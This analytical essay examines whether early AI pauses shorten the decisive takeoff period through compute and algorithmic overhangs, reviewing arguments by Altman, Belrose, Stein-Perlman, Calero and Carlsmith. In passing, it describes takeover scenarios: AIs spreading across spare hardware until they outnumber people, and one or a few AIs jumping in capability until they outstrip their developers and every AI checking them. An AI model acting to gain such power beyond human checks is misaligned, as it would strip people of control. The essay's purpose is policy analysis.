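# Does slowing AI early make the decisive period shorter? Pauses, overhangs and lock-in

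## What an overhang is and what a lock-in window is

Proposals to pause or slow AI development go back at least to 2023. They usually aim to gain time for safety research, legislation, and public debate about who should control the technology. A longstanding objection is that the extra time may come too early to be of most use. While developers hold back, some of the inputs to AI progress keep accumulating, and developers can use them all at once when the restraint ends. Progress would then be faster than it otherwise would have been, perhaps during the months when people make irreversible decisions about who holds power. Defenders of restraint reply that a year of delay still gives people an extra year, or that the effect depends on when the restraint comes and what it holds back.

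Suppose governments forbid developers for one year to train models more capable than today's best, while chip factories keep working. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading company's compute (its chips, with the data centers and electricity behind them) doubles every six months. At that rate, the company ends the pause with four times the compute it had at the start. How much this speeds up its research depends on the *research elasticity*, which measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan uses 0.5, and at that value four times the compute doubles the speed. Progress therefore resumes at twice the speed it had when the pause began. Does the pause give people more time to settle arrangements that may become permanent, or does it delay the decisive period and make it shorter?

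A company with extra chips does not have to move faster. Gan calculates that a company that normally puts half its compute into making models more capable could start a year late and follow its old path at its old speed with an eighth of its compute. The rest could go to safety research or to customers. A company with rivals behind it might not choose this. The fourfold figure may also be too high, because it extends a trend from years when nobody forbade training, and a company barred from training might order fewer chips.

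### What goes into AI progress, and what can pile up

AI progress depends on four inputs: chips, methods, research labor and money. Companies use chips to train new models, to run experiments that help researchers find better ways to train them, and to run finished models for customers (*inference*). Methods are the designs and training procedures, and a better method achieves the same capability with fewer chips. People used to do all the research labor, but AI systems now do more and more of it. Money pays for the other three inputs, and its supply depends on what companies earn and what investors expect.

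How far progress in methods depends on chips is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete depends on compute and methods, and progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. Given the steady growth of both compute and task length in recent years, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper describes its assumption about methods as contestable, and the effect of a pause depends heavily on it. If finding better methods takes large experiments, a rule that keeps chips away from research also keeps methods from accumulating. But if researchers can get far with small experiments and hard thinking, methods accumulate anyway.

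An *overhang* is capability that developers could gain quickly once a restraint ends, because some input grew while it was unused. A *compute overhang* (also hardware overhang) consists of chips and data centers. An *algorithmic overhang* consists of methods that people know, or could easily find, but have not yet applied at full scale. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, is a temporary pause under which companies must spend all their compute on serving customers. The project thinks the biggest pitfalls are that companies might generate training data for later use and that their staff would go on finding cheaper ways to run models. Both activities could build up an overhang, because they would help a company move faster after the pause without training a better model during it.

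People sometimes confuse an overhang with the *release gap*, the difference between the best model a developer has and the best one the public can use. In a release gap, the capability already exists, and the developer may be using it every day. A rule that delayed releases but allowed training would widen the gap without building up an overhang. When the withheld model came out, the public would see a jump in capability, but the developer would have passed through the intermediate levels months earlier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that a leading company that automates its own research could open a growing release gap and thereby gain economic power or an edge in cyber operations and persuasion, though IFP calls these risks speculative. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research,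 in which case the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it to build the next.

### Two senses of "hardware overhang"

The phrase is older than the debate about pauses, and it used to mean something else. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a hardware overhang is spare hardware on which the first advanced AI could immediately be copied or improved. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes how one could arise. Computing power keeps doubling while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, cheap computers are everywhere, and AIs could spread across them until they outnumber people. *Hardware overhang*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, similarly defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists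 by the time the software does. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, adds that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

In that picture, the hardware is spare because the right software did not exist, not because anyone held back, and the important quantity is how much spare hardware there is when the software arrives. In the pause debate, an overhang is growth forgone during a restraint, so the important quantity is how much more developers could do when the restraint ends than when it began.

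The two overhangs can vary independently. If no government ever restrains AI, the pause overhang is zero. Bostrom's overhang could still be enormous, even if every chip in the world is busy serving customers when some company builds a system able to do AI research on its own, because the company could turn its chips over to copies of that system within days. A six-month pause long before any such system exists would leave a pause overhang, but developers may use that up in a year or two of quick catching up, and have no more spare hardware at the critical moment than they would have had without the pause. Switching from one sense to the other without saying so can make an early, short pause look more dangerous than it is, or a world without pauses look safer than it is.

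### Lock-in and its window

*Lock-in* means that an arrangement of power or values becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely. Past arrangements mostly had weak points. Rulers died, soldiers refused to fire, officials changed sides, and rivals grew stronger.

An authoritarian state with advanced AI is the example that comes up most readily. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, and he pointed to China's combination of autocratic government, high-tech surveillance and strong AI. A government that relies on human police and informers can lose them. One that relies on AI systems to watch the population and carry out orders would have removed a weak point that has brought down many regimes. That makes the arrangement more durable, though "indefinitely"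 is a much stronger claim than Amodei's, and a regime of this sort could still fall out with its neighbors or split at the top. (How a lock-in would come about is a large question of its own.)

The *lock-in window* is the period in which such an arrangement can be fixed in place but can still be contested. It opens when someone first has the means to make the arrangement last and closes when nobody has the means to undo it.

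No one can observe the lock-in window directly, so the usual stand-in is the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that automates AI research engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls the first an *Automated Coder*, which fully automates software engineering, and the second *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*. It supposes that 1.5 years lie between them at full speed. Gan's model uses the same figure, but this isn't independent evidence, because Gan took it from the project, which offered it as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The takeoff period may also start later or end earlier than the window. A company or a government might entrench itself with weaker AI than an Automated Coder, and courts, voters and foreign powers might still be able to contest an arrangement some time after AI has overtaken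 the experts.

The takeoff period might be so short because of a *software intelligence explosion*, a rapid, self-reinforcing process in which AI systems find better AI methods, those methods yield more capable systems on the same chips, and those systems do research faster. The loop speeds up only if each round adds more research ability than the next round of discoveries requires, and discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Gan's scenario includes some of this feedback, with research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start for the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which methods cannot advance quickly unless experimental compute grows, an assumption that rules out the explosion.

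Part of the loop is already operating. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, primarily because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Companies were also adding chips over the same period, so the speed-up does not show how far software alone could go.

### Before the window, waiting inside it, crossing it

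Suppose three policies each delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year. They can still put the year in three different places.

A pause well before the Automated Coder adds time before the window. Legislators and safety researchers can both use that time, but the researchers have only the weaker models of the day to work with. This is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

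A pause after the Automated Coder has been built adds *waiting time*, which is time spent at one capability level. Researchers can then study a system that resembles the dangerous ones and get its help, and the public can see what is coming. But waiting also adds risk, because Gan counts a "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in use at all, which grows each month the model runs.

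*Crossing time* is the time spent moving from one level to the next, and a policy can lengthen it too. Amodei has suggested that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Despite the name "waiting period", this would mostly add crossing time, because development would continue with the older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. The time between the two milestones would therefore grow by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. This figure is rough because it is the difference between medians of wide distributions.

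Much of the dispute about overhangs depends on which of these kinds of time a writer means. For example, suppose the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed, but a year's worth of extra chips shortens it to 12.

| When the one-year pause comes | Waiting time in the window | Crossing time | Length of the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Years earlier, with the extra chips still there when takeoff begins | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months |
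| Years earlier, with developers fully caught up before takeoff begins | 0 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| At the Automated Coder | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The pause at the Automated Coder added six months to the whole window, but it shortened the crossing time, because AI moves through every later level faster than it would have. Whether the pause helped depends on what the time is for. Negotiating a treaty takes calendar months, and it may not matter much whether capability stands still during them. Checking each new system before it builds its successor takes time at every level, and a long wait at the first level cannot fully replace those checks.

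### Who proposes restraint in 2026

*Pacing*, this year's popular term, means deliberately moderating when AI above a given capability is developed, by a pause or by slower progress. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the broader term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Some writers distinguish pacing from pausing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that a pause halts progress and resumes it later in a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed, and that nobody has worked out what this would involve. Under IFP's interpretation, "paced" AI research might still improve AI much faster than today's research does.

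On July 9 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the arrival at 2030 if the two governments don't act. Later that month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026); IFP later put the number at over 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The same month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei's September essay called for slower capability gains, through outside evaluators working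 inside the companies, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. On November 18 Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed capping the share of compute that companies spend on capability research at 15 percent, which they roughly estimate would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that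 its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replied the next day that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

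## The case that early restraint shortens the decisive period

Two essays from 2023 gave the overhang objection its present form. Sam Altman published one for OpenAI in February, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose published the other later that year, during an online debate about pausing AI. They had different targets, but the argument they share has five steps:

1. Restraint on AI development will not last. Governments will lift it, or rivals will get around it.
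2. Some inputs, above all chips, keep growing in the meantime.
3. When the restraint ends, developers use what has piled up, and capability rises faster than it would have otherwise.
4. Time spent close to powerful AI is worth more than time spent years before it.
5. So early restraint gives up good time to get bad time.

The argument depends on each of its first four steps. The step about catching up may be wrong, because a company that resumes training might just improve at its old rate. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists this possibility among the open questions.

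### Altman's safest quadrant

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that the world should meet AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) gradually. OpenAI would release a series of increasingly strong models, so that people could get used to them and legislators could respond while the stakes were still fairly low. He wanted to avoid developers having only one chance to get things right.

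Altman then asked whether AGI will come soon or late, and whether the takeoff after it will be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought soon and slow was the safest of the four combinations. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", and there would be "less of a compute overhang", which would make a slow takeoff more likely.

Altman's overhang is closer to Bostrom's than to the one in the pause debate. If the first AGI needs nearly all the chips a company can buy, the company can't scale up much further until somebody builds more chip factories. If AGI arrives ten years later, when the same computation costs a small fraction as much, the company can immediately train something far larger or run many copies. A decade of bad luck in research would have the same effect as a decade-long pause.

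In the essay, Altman also supported some restraint. He suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models, and he expected that slowing down "at critical junctures" would be important. His view was roughly that developers should use up the spare chips early and slow down later.

According to the longer version of the argument for short timelines and a slow, continuous takeoff, a slow takeoff that comes late would be the best choice if people could choose, because it offers just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Short timelines are attractive only because they might make a slow takeoff more likely. In 2023 there were some reasons to think so. A handful of companies led the field, all were Western, and most acknowledged the risks. Training took so much compute that outsiders could tell who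 was doing it. Any of this could change with time. The stock of chips could also jump because of a new computing technology, a large influx of investment, or a moratorium on large training runs that left the hardware idle.

The argument also depends on the claim that time during takeoff is especially valuable. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very capable systems and use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. Legislators tend to respond to technology that already exists. The public would have time to learn what AI does well and how people misuse it.

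This leads to the odd recommendation that a leading company should use all the available chips now, even if AGI comes sooner, because chips already in use can't produce a jump later. That conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to build AI quickly. It might still be right, but that depends on how much influence a company has over the speed of takeoff. If that speed depends mostly on how hard the next improvements are, a company that hurries loses time before takeoff and does little to slow it.

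### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would harm safety research, make a sudden takeoff more likely, and push AI development underground or into countries with looser rules.

Belrose argued that safety research depends on feedback, because nobody gets a complex system right the first time. Researchers have to observe how it misbehaves, choose a correction and try again. A pause in 2023 would have left them testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". She offered the years before GPT-3, released in 2020, as a natural experiment. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose thought this work achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading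 misleading ideas. She expected a pause to lead to another period like it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no capable language models, whereas in a pause they would keep the best ones that existed when it began. How much they could learn from those models depends on when the pause begins. A pause beginning in December 2026 would leave them with models that can do original mathematics; *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Belrose's objection applies much less to that pause than to the one she was writing about.

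Belrose observed that most pause proposals left chip research alone, which governments would find hard to stop because chips have so many other uses. She assumed that the computing power one dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. On that assumption, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much more powerful models. Lifting it in stages would help, but the computing power that developers could legally use would still grow faster than without the pause.

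These numbers are for very long pauses. At the same rate, a dollar buys only about 32 percent more computing power after one year, and about 15 percent more after six months. With Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, the one-year gain would speed up research by about 15 percent, compared with a doubling in Gan's own example. Most of the difference comes from spending, because companies have been buying far more chips as well as better ones. A short pause would therefore create a large overhang only if investors kept paying for data centers that nobody was allowed to use to train better models.

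In the concentration of power that Belrose feared, "one or a handful of AIs" suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power themselves. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to jumps of this kind. When progress is slow, each system is only a little stronger than its predecessor, and people can use the well-tested predecessor to check the new one. After a jump, the new AI may be smarter than its developers and all the AIs they trust combined.

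A company or government could gain sudden power in the same way, but only if its AI capabilities jumped while its rivals' did not. When a pause ends, every company that obeyed it can resume on the same day. One company might still pull far ahead, perhaps because it has the most chips or because it cheated, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Belrose expected any real pause to cover only some countries. Progress elsewhere would limit how long it could last, because political pressure to lift it quickly would grow as the other countries caught up. That supports her claim that restraint won't end gradually, but it also makes the jump smaller for the world as a whole. She assumed that AI outside the pause would keep improving, though somewhat more slowly. If so, people would have seen some of the intermediate systems abroad before the pausing countries resumed.

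She opposed a global pause too, for a different reason. She thought enforcing one would take a global authority strong enough to create a serious risk of permanent tyranny. This danger of lock-in comes from the restraint itself and would remain even with no overhang.

### When a later start means a faster passage

People sometimes object that "the later takeoff starts, the faster it goes". This is true if the end date is fixed. Suppose takeoff would run from January 2030 to July 2031 without restraint, which is 18 months. If restraint delays the start by a year and the end date stays the same, takeoff lasts only six months. But if the end also moves by a year, takeoff still lasts 18 months, and everybody has an extra year before it starts.

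If restraint delays the start of the takeoff period by *d* months and the end by *e* months, the period's length changes by *e* − *d* months. It gets shorter only if the end is delayed less than the start.

The end of the decisive period would stay fixed if it depended entirely on something the restraint didn't affect. For example, Top-Expert-Dominating AI might need a certain amount of compute, which chip factories will supply in July 2031 whatever the rules on training are. But if chip factories, data center construction and AI research all stopped for a year and then resumed where they left off, the start and end of the period would both come a year later. Most proposals fall between these two cases, because chip production continues but developers lose a year of large training runs and of the experience and revenue that come with them.

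Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how much more valuable a month during takeoff is than an earlier one. A 12-month delay at the start adds 12 months before takeoff and removes 12 − *e* months during it, so restraint breaks even when one month during takeoff is worth 12 / (12 − *e*) earlier months.

| How far the end moves | Length of the takeoff period | Earlier months that one takeoff month must be worth for restraint to break even |
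| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 6 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 9 months | 15 months | 4 |
| 12 months | 18 months | No months lost, so restraint gains at any value |

In the top row the argument succeeds if later time is worth any more than earlier time, because restraint is then a loss. If the end moves by nine months, the argument succeeds only if a takeoff month is worth more than four ordinary ones. That could be true, because safety research may be many times as productive when the dangerous systems are close. But neither Altman nor Belrose estimated how far the end would move, so their premises don't settle whether early restraint gains or loses. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* makes a related criticism, that the objection lets a second-order effect outweigh the first-order gain in time.

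### The dispute over Altman's chips

A year after Altman's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with his worry about a compute overhang. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise that much, but even one percent of it would have nearly doubled the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would probably bring AGI sooner, which Altman had said he preferred, but they would also make the takeoff faster, which he had said was dangerous.

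Defenders of the plan replied that chips are dangerous only if they pile up unused. If developers use each new batch immediately, capability rises steadily and they can learn from failures along the way. It would be worse if people neglected AI for twenty years while computers became cheap, because the first person to find the right method could then make very large advances very quickly.

The reply answers the worry about an overhang built up during a pause. It works less well against the overhang in Altman's essay, which is the total hardware that exists when AGI arrives, whether or not it is in use. Extra chips shorten the takeoff period if they bring its end forward more than its start. Chips that arrive years ahead may move both dates by about the same amount, but chips that arrive once AI can do the research mostly bring the end forward. Because factories take years to build, a plan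 financed in 2024 could well deliver many of its chips at that later stage, when they would shorten the period most.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives some support to both Altman's critics and his allies. In this simple model, a takeoff can draw on unspent investment and on improvements in hardware and software. If AGI is near, a pause in software progress can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, but so can more investment, because either lets developers run more AI researchers when takeoff begins. Someone who opposes a pause for this reason should also be uneasy about a rush to build data centers.

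The hardware buildup continued anyway. In August 2025, Altman expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). In June 2026, the company unveiled its own inference chip, Jalapeño (Semafor, 2026, *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips*). Inference chips matter to this argument because running finished models includes running thousands of copies of an AI researcher.

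### The view in 2026

Altman himself now supports restraint. In September he wrote that pacing is not stopping and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). He accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Landymore writes that on November 30 he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as safety measures improve, though he still thought it imperative to build smarter AI. His emphasis has changed since 2023, but this isn't clearly a reversal, because his 2023 essay already left room for slowing down near the end.

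The compute half of his old argument reappears in *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's reply to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to stop data center construction. Leicht thinks the world has "little to no 'compute overhang'", because researchers found the necessary methods about as early as the hardware allowed. Further progress therefore has to wait for new data centers, and only a few large, visible companies can take part. He thinks a pause would put this fortunate position at risk. He worries less about a leap by today's companies than about a restart under worse conditions, with autocracies or secretive governments in the lead.

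*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* answers that compute overhang hardly matters, since taking humans out of AI research will speed up progress far more. Leicht replied that a pause would damage developers' finances so badly that the present industry might not survive, and some of its compute would go to other uses. Others would then look for new routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones that need less hardware and are harder to monitor. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, similarly expects a pause to cause an AI winter in which investment dries up and only chips continue to improve, slowly.

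That may be a good reason to oppose a pause, but it is close to the opposite of the overhang argument. If investors flee, companies end the pause with somewhat cheaper chips and less money to buy them, not with four times the compute. Opponents can warn that a pause would wreck the industry or that it would set up a sudden jump in progress, but it's hard to see how the same pause could do both. New methods might still accumulate during an AI winter, though fewer people would be paid to find them.

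Calero makes the most careful recent version of this argument in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). Calero's "critical window" is the range of capabilities, just before AI becomes dangerous, at which preparation does the most good. A six-month pause that ends before this window would at best delay all later progress by six months and leave the time inside the window unchanged. In practice, better chips and methods would speed up progress after the pause, though AI would not fully catch up to where it would have been. If AI passes through the window while it is still catching up, it spends less time there, and the pause has made things slightly worse.

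According to Calero, how much a pause shortens the window depends on the pause's length, its strictness and how far away the window is when it ends. A longer or stricter pause builds up more overhang. But the earlier a pause ends before the window, the more time developers have to use up the overhang first, and the effect on the window returns to neutral. The earliest pauses, which get the least safety research done, may therefore also be the least likely to shorten the window. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable and would want any slowdown to continue through the window, with limits that governments can tighten or relax as evidence comes in.

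Some supporters of restraint accept part of this. Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible, but lists overhangs among the ways it can backfire, because society may not have adapted to the progress that has built up. Carlsmith also notes that methods are harder to restrain than chips, so any compute outside the rules becomes more powerful as methods improve. But Carlsmith rejects the model of a single pause followed by a sudden release of built-up progress. In the regimes Carlsmith prefers, developers have to meet safety standards before each new level of capability, and restraint continues after the first approval. The premise that restraint will not last would then hold only if such a regime collapsed, whereas a single pause can simply reach its planned end.

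## The case that restraint gains time on balance

Defenders of restraint usually accept that progress might speed up for a while after a pause, but they argue that the speed-up takes back only part of the time gained. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, treats the rebound as second-order because without the delay there would be nothing to rebound from. A second-order effect can still be larger than the first-order one, but the essay advises assuming that it isn't until somebody has looked closely at the specific case.

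A rebound plausibly makes a pause less useful than it first looks, but it is much harder to show that the rebound makes a pause worse than no pause at all. Safety researchers would have to know less when AI reached a given capability than they would have known without the pause. This could happen if they learn most from models that are close to superhuman, and if the rebound shortens their time with those models so much that the extra time beforehand doesn't make up for it.

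The essay illustrates this with a made-up capability scale from 0 to 10. On one path, capability rises by one point per time step. On the other, developers stay at 0 for nine steps and gain all ten points in the last one. Both paths reach 10 at the same time, and the smooth path gives researchers far more time with strong models. But this comparison assumes that AI becomes dangerous at 10. If it becomes dangerous at 2, the smooth path reaches that level after two steps and the other path after more than nine. The comparison also assumes that developers recover all ten points at once, when they might recover only four or five. Finally, it assumes that lessons from safe models still apply to dangerous ones.

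The time lost also depends on the speed of the rebound. Suppose the takeoff period would last 18 months without a pause, and the overhang is large enough to cover all of it. If developers need 15 months to work through the overhang, the period is three months shorter. It loses most of its 18 months only if they can work through the overhang in a few months, which the essay treats as unlikely. That was a fair guess in 2023, when people did nearly all the research. It is less safe now that AI does a growing share, because research could go fastest at the capability levels where time is most valuable.

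### Two conditions for a rebound

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, states that a cap on training compute would lead to rapid progress later if and only if two conditions hold. The cap must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and progress must be able to return roughly to where it would have been without the cap.

The first condition is mostly about politics. A cap could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a scare about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman finds a sudden end plausible "but far from inevitable", and recommends that legislators decide in advance what comes next, such as a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests for each large training run. (A stop might also never end, as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns, in which case nothing rebounds.)

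Several supporters of restraint have never proposed a pause that simply ends. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one of them complained that Belrose had ignored half the meaning of "stop-gap", which implies that something follows. This commenter wanted governments to start by monitoring compute and making clear that laws apply to AI systems. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In principle, this avoids a sudden release, though a close race might leave little room to go slowly. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* adds that one successful pause would make a second more likely.

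For the second condition, Stein-Perlman offers two simple models. In the first, a lab that stops and restarts jumps straight back to an underlying curve of progress. In the second, the lab resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a pause delays everything afterwards by its full length.

Suppose that without restraint the Automated Coder would arrive in January 2030 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in July 2031. Suppose also that governments impose a two-year pause, either well before takeoff or overlapping with it.

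| Pause | What the lab does afterwards | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Total delay | Crossing time in takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 to January 2029 | Jumps to the old curve | January 2030 | July 2031 | 0 months | 18 months |
| January 2027 to January 2029 | Resumes at the old rate | January 2032 | July 2033 | 24 months | 18 months |
| January 2029 to January 2031 | Jumps to the old curve | January 2031 | July 2031 | 0 months | 6 months |
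| January 2029 to January 2031 | Resumes at the old rate | January 2032 | July 2033 | 24 months | 18 months |

Only one of the four cases shortens the crossing time, and it is the strongest form of the overhang objection. In that case, the lab jumps back to the old curve in January 2031, passes through the first twelve months of takeoff in a day, and reaches the end no later than it would have without the pause. If the lab jumps back after the earlier pause, takeoff is neither delayed nor shortened, but people lose the chance to get used to two years of intermediate models one at a time.

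Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. Restraint can still gain time in the cases between them. If, after the later pause, the lab immediately recovers half of the two years it lost, it has an Automated Coder in January 2031 and reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI after the usual 18 months, in July 2032. The pause has then delayed the end by a year without shortening the crossing. If the lab recovers three-quarters, the end comes six months later than without a pause, but the crossing takes 12 months instead of 18. In that case, people have to choose between more time in total and more time during takeoff.

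One way to guess how much a lab could recover is to ask how good a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been far weaker than GPT-4, then compute alone doesn't put a lab back on the curve. The lab also needs the methods and the practice of the years in between. (How much of this piles up during a pause is a question of measurement, and the evidence on it is a subject of its own.)

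### Progress feeds on progress

A lab that pauses can jump back to the old curve only if the curve keeps rising in the meantime, and much of that rise comes from the labs' own work. Stein-Perlman's example is that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A lab that skipped the smaller run has more chips but knows less about what goes wrong at that scale.

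Labs lose more than experience during a pause. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for larger ones, and attract investors and talented researchers. They also give researchers better tools and produce data on how people use the models. But a frightening new capability could slow progress by turning the public or the government against AI, and nobody would see it during a pause. On balance, Stein-Perlman expects these feedback loops to speed up progress, so a lab deprived of them for two years would find it even harder to catch up.

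*Against "argument from overhang risk"* extends the point to the rest of the industry. If the labs buy less, chip designers have less reason to spend on research, manufacturers build fewer factories, and fewer people enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in order. An engineer who needs the result of one experiment to design the next can't fit two years of experiments into a month, however many chips are available. According to the essay, a sharp jump would be much less surprising if a pause held back only one input while everything else carried on.

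The historical record gives some support to this. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for a technology that had stopped for a while and then caught up with its earlier trend, as AI might after a five-year ban, and its short answer was "No". The discussion below the post allows for a partial exception in land speed records, which caught up only temporarily, and perhaps another in the US Navy between the world wars. This evidence is not decisive, because a good parallel would need an input that kept growing throughout the pause with other customers paying for it, as they do for chips. Stein-Perlman doubted that a great parallel exists.

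### If the money goes away

In November 2026, wolajacy predicted an AI winter, based on the view that only two forces drive AI forward. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, works slowly. Investment works quickly but depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. On this view, progress looks exponential because of enormous, self-reinforcing spending, and the exponential disappears once you control for the amount invested. If a pause stopped that cycle of spending, restarting it would be difficult. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so wants developers to go ahead while funding is available.

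If this is right, most of the rebound disappears. On Gan's figures, a company would end a two-year pause with 16 times the compute and do research four times as fast. But at the rate Belrose assumed, a dollar buys only about 1.7 times as much computing power after two years. A company relying on cheaper chips alone would then do research about 1.3 times as fast, even if it had replaced every chip it owned at the old cost.

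Some evidence suggests that AI investment is fragile. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, the economist Krugman (2026) predicted that companies would postpone or cancel many announced projects, because the buildout increasingly depends on borrowing and lenders are becoming reluctant. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that AI optimism had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, so news of a pause could badly hurt the market. But if Krugman is right, spending will fall short of announced plans even if nobody pauses. Progress without a pause would then be slower too, and a pause would interrupt a smaller boom.

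Milder restraint might not frighten investors. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reported a Wall Street veteran's view that a slowdown could extend the boom. If so, chips would keep arriving, and the rebound would again be possible.

### What Carlsmith thinks restraint can buy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, bases his case for restraint on the time safety research takes, not on the rebound being small. If developers build each new generation of AI before anybody knows how to make it safe, humanity could go extinct. Some opponents of restraint admit that this is realistic. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the scenarios where only a significant slowdown would save humanity.

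Carlsmith then asks how much delay would be worthwhile if governments could start and stop it perfectly. Delay can do harm, because safe superintelligence might prevent deaths and disasters that happen in the meantime. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence abolished both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could quite easily achieve this for some years, while researchers are still making the easier discoveries, but maybe not for decades.

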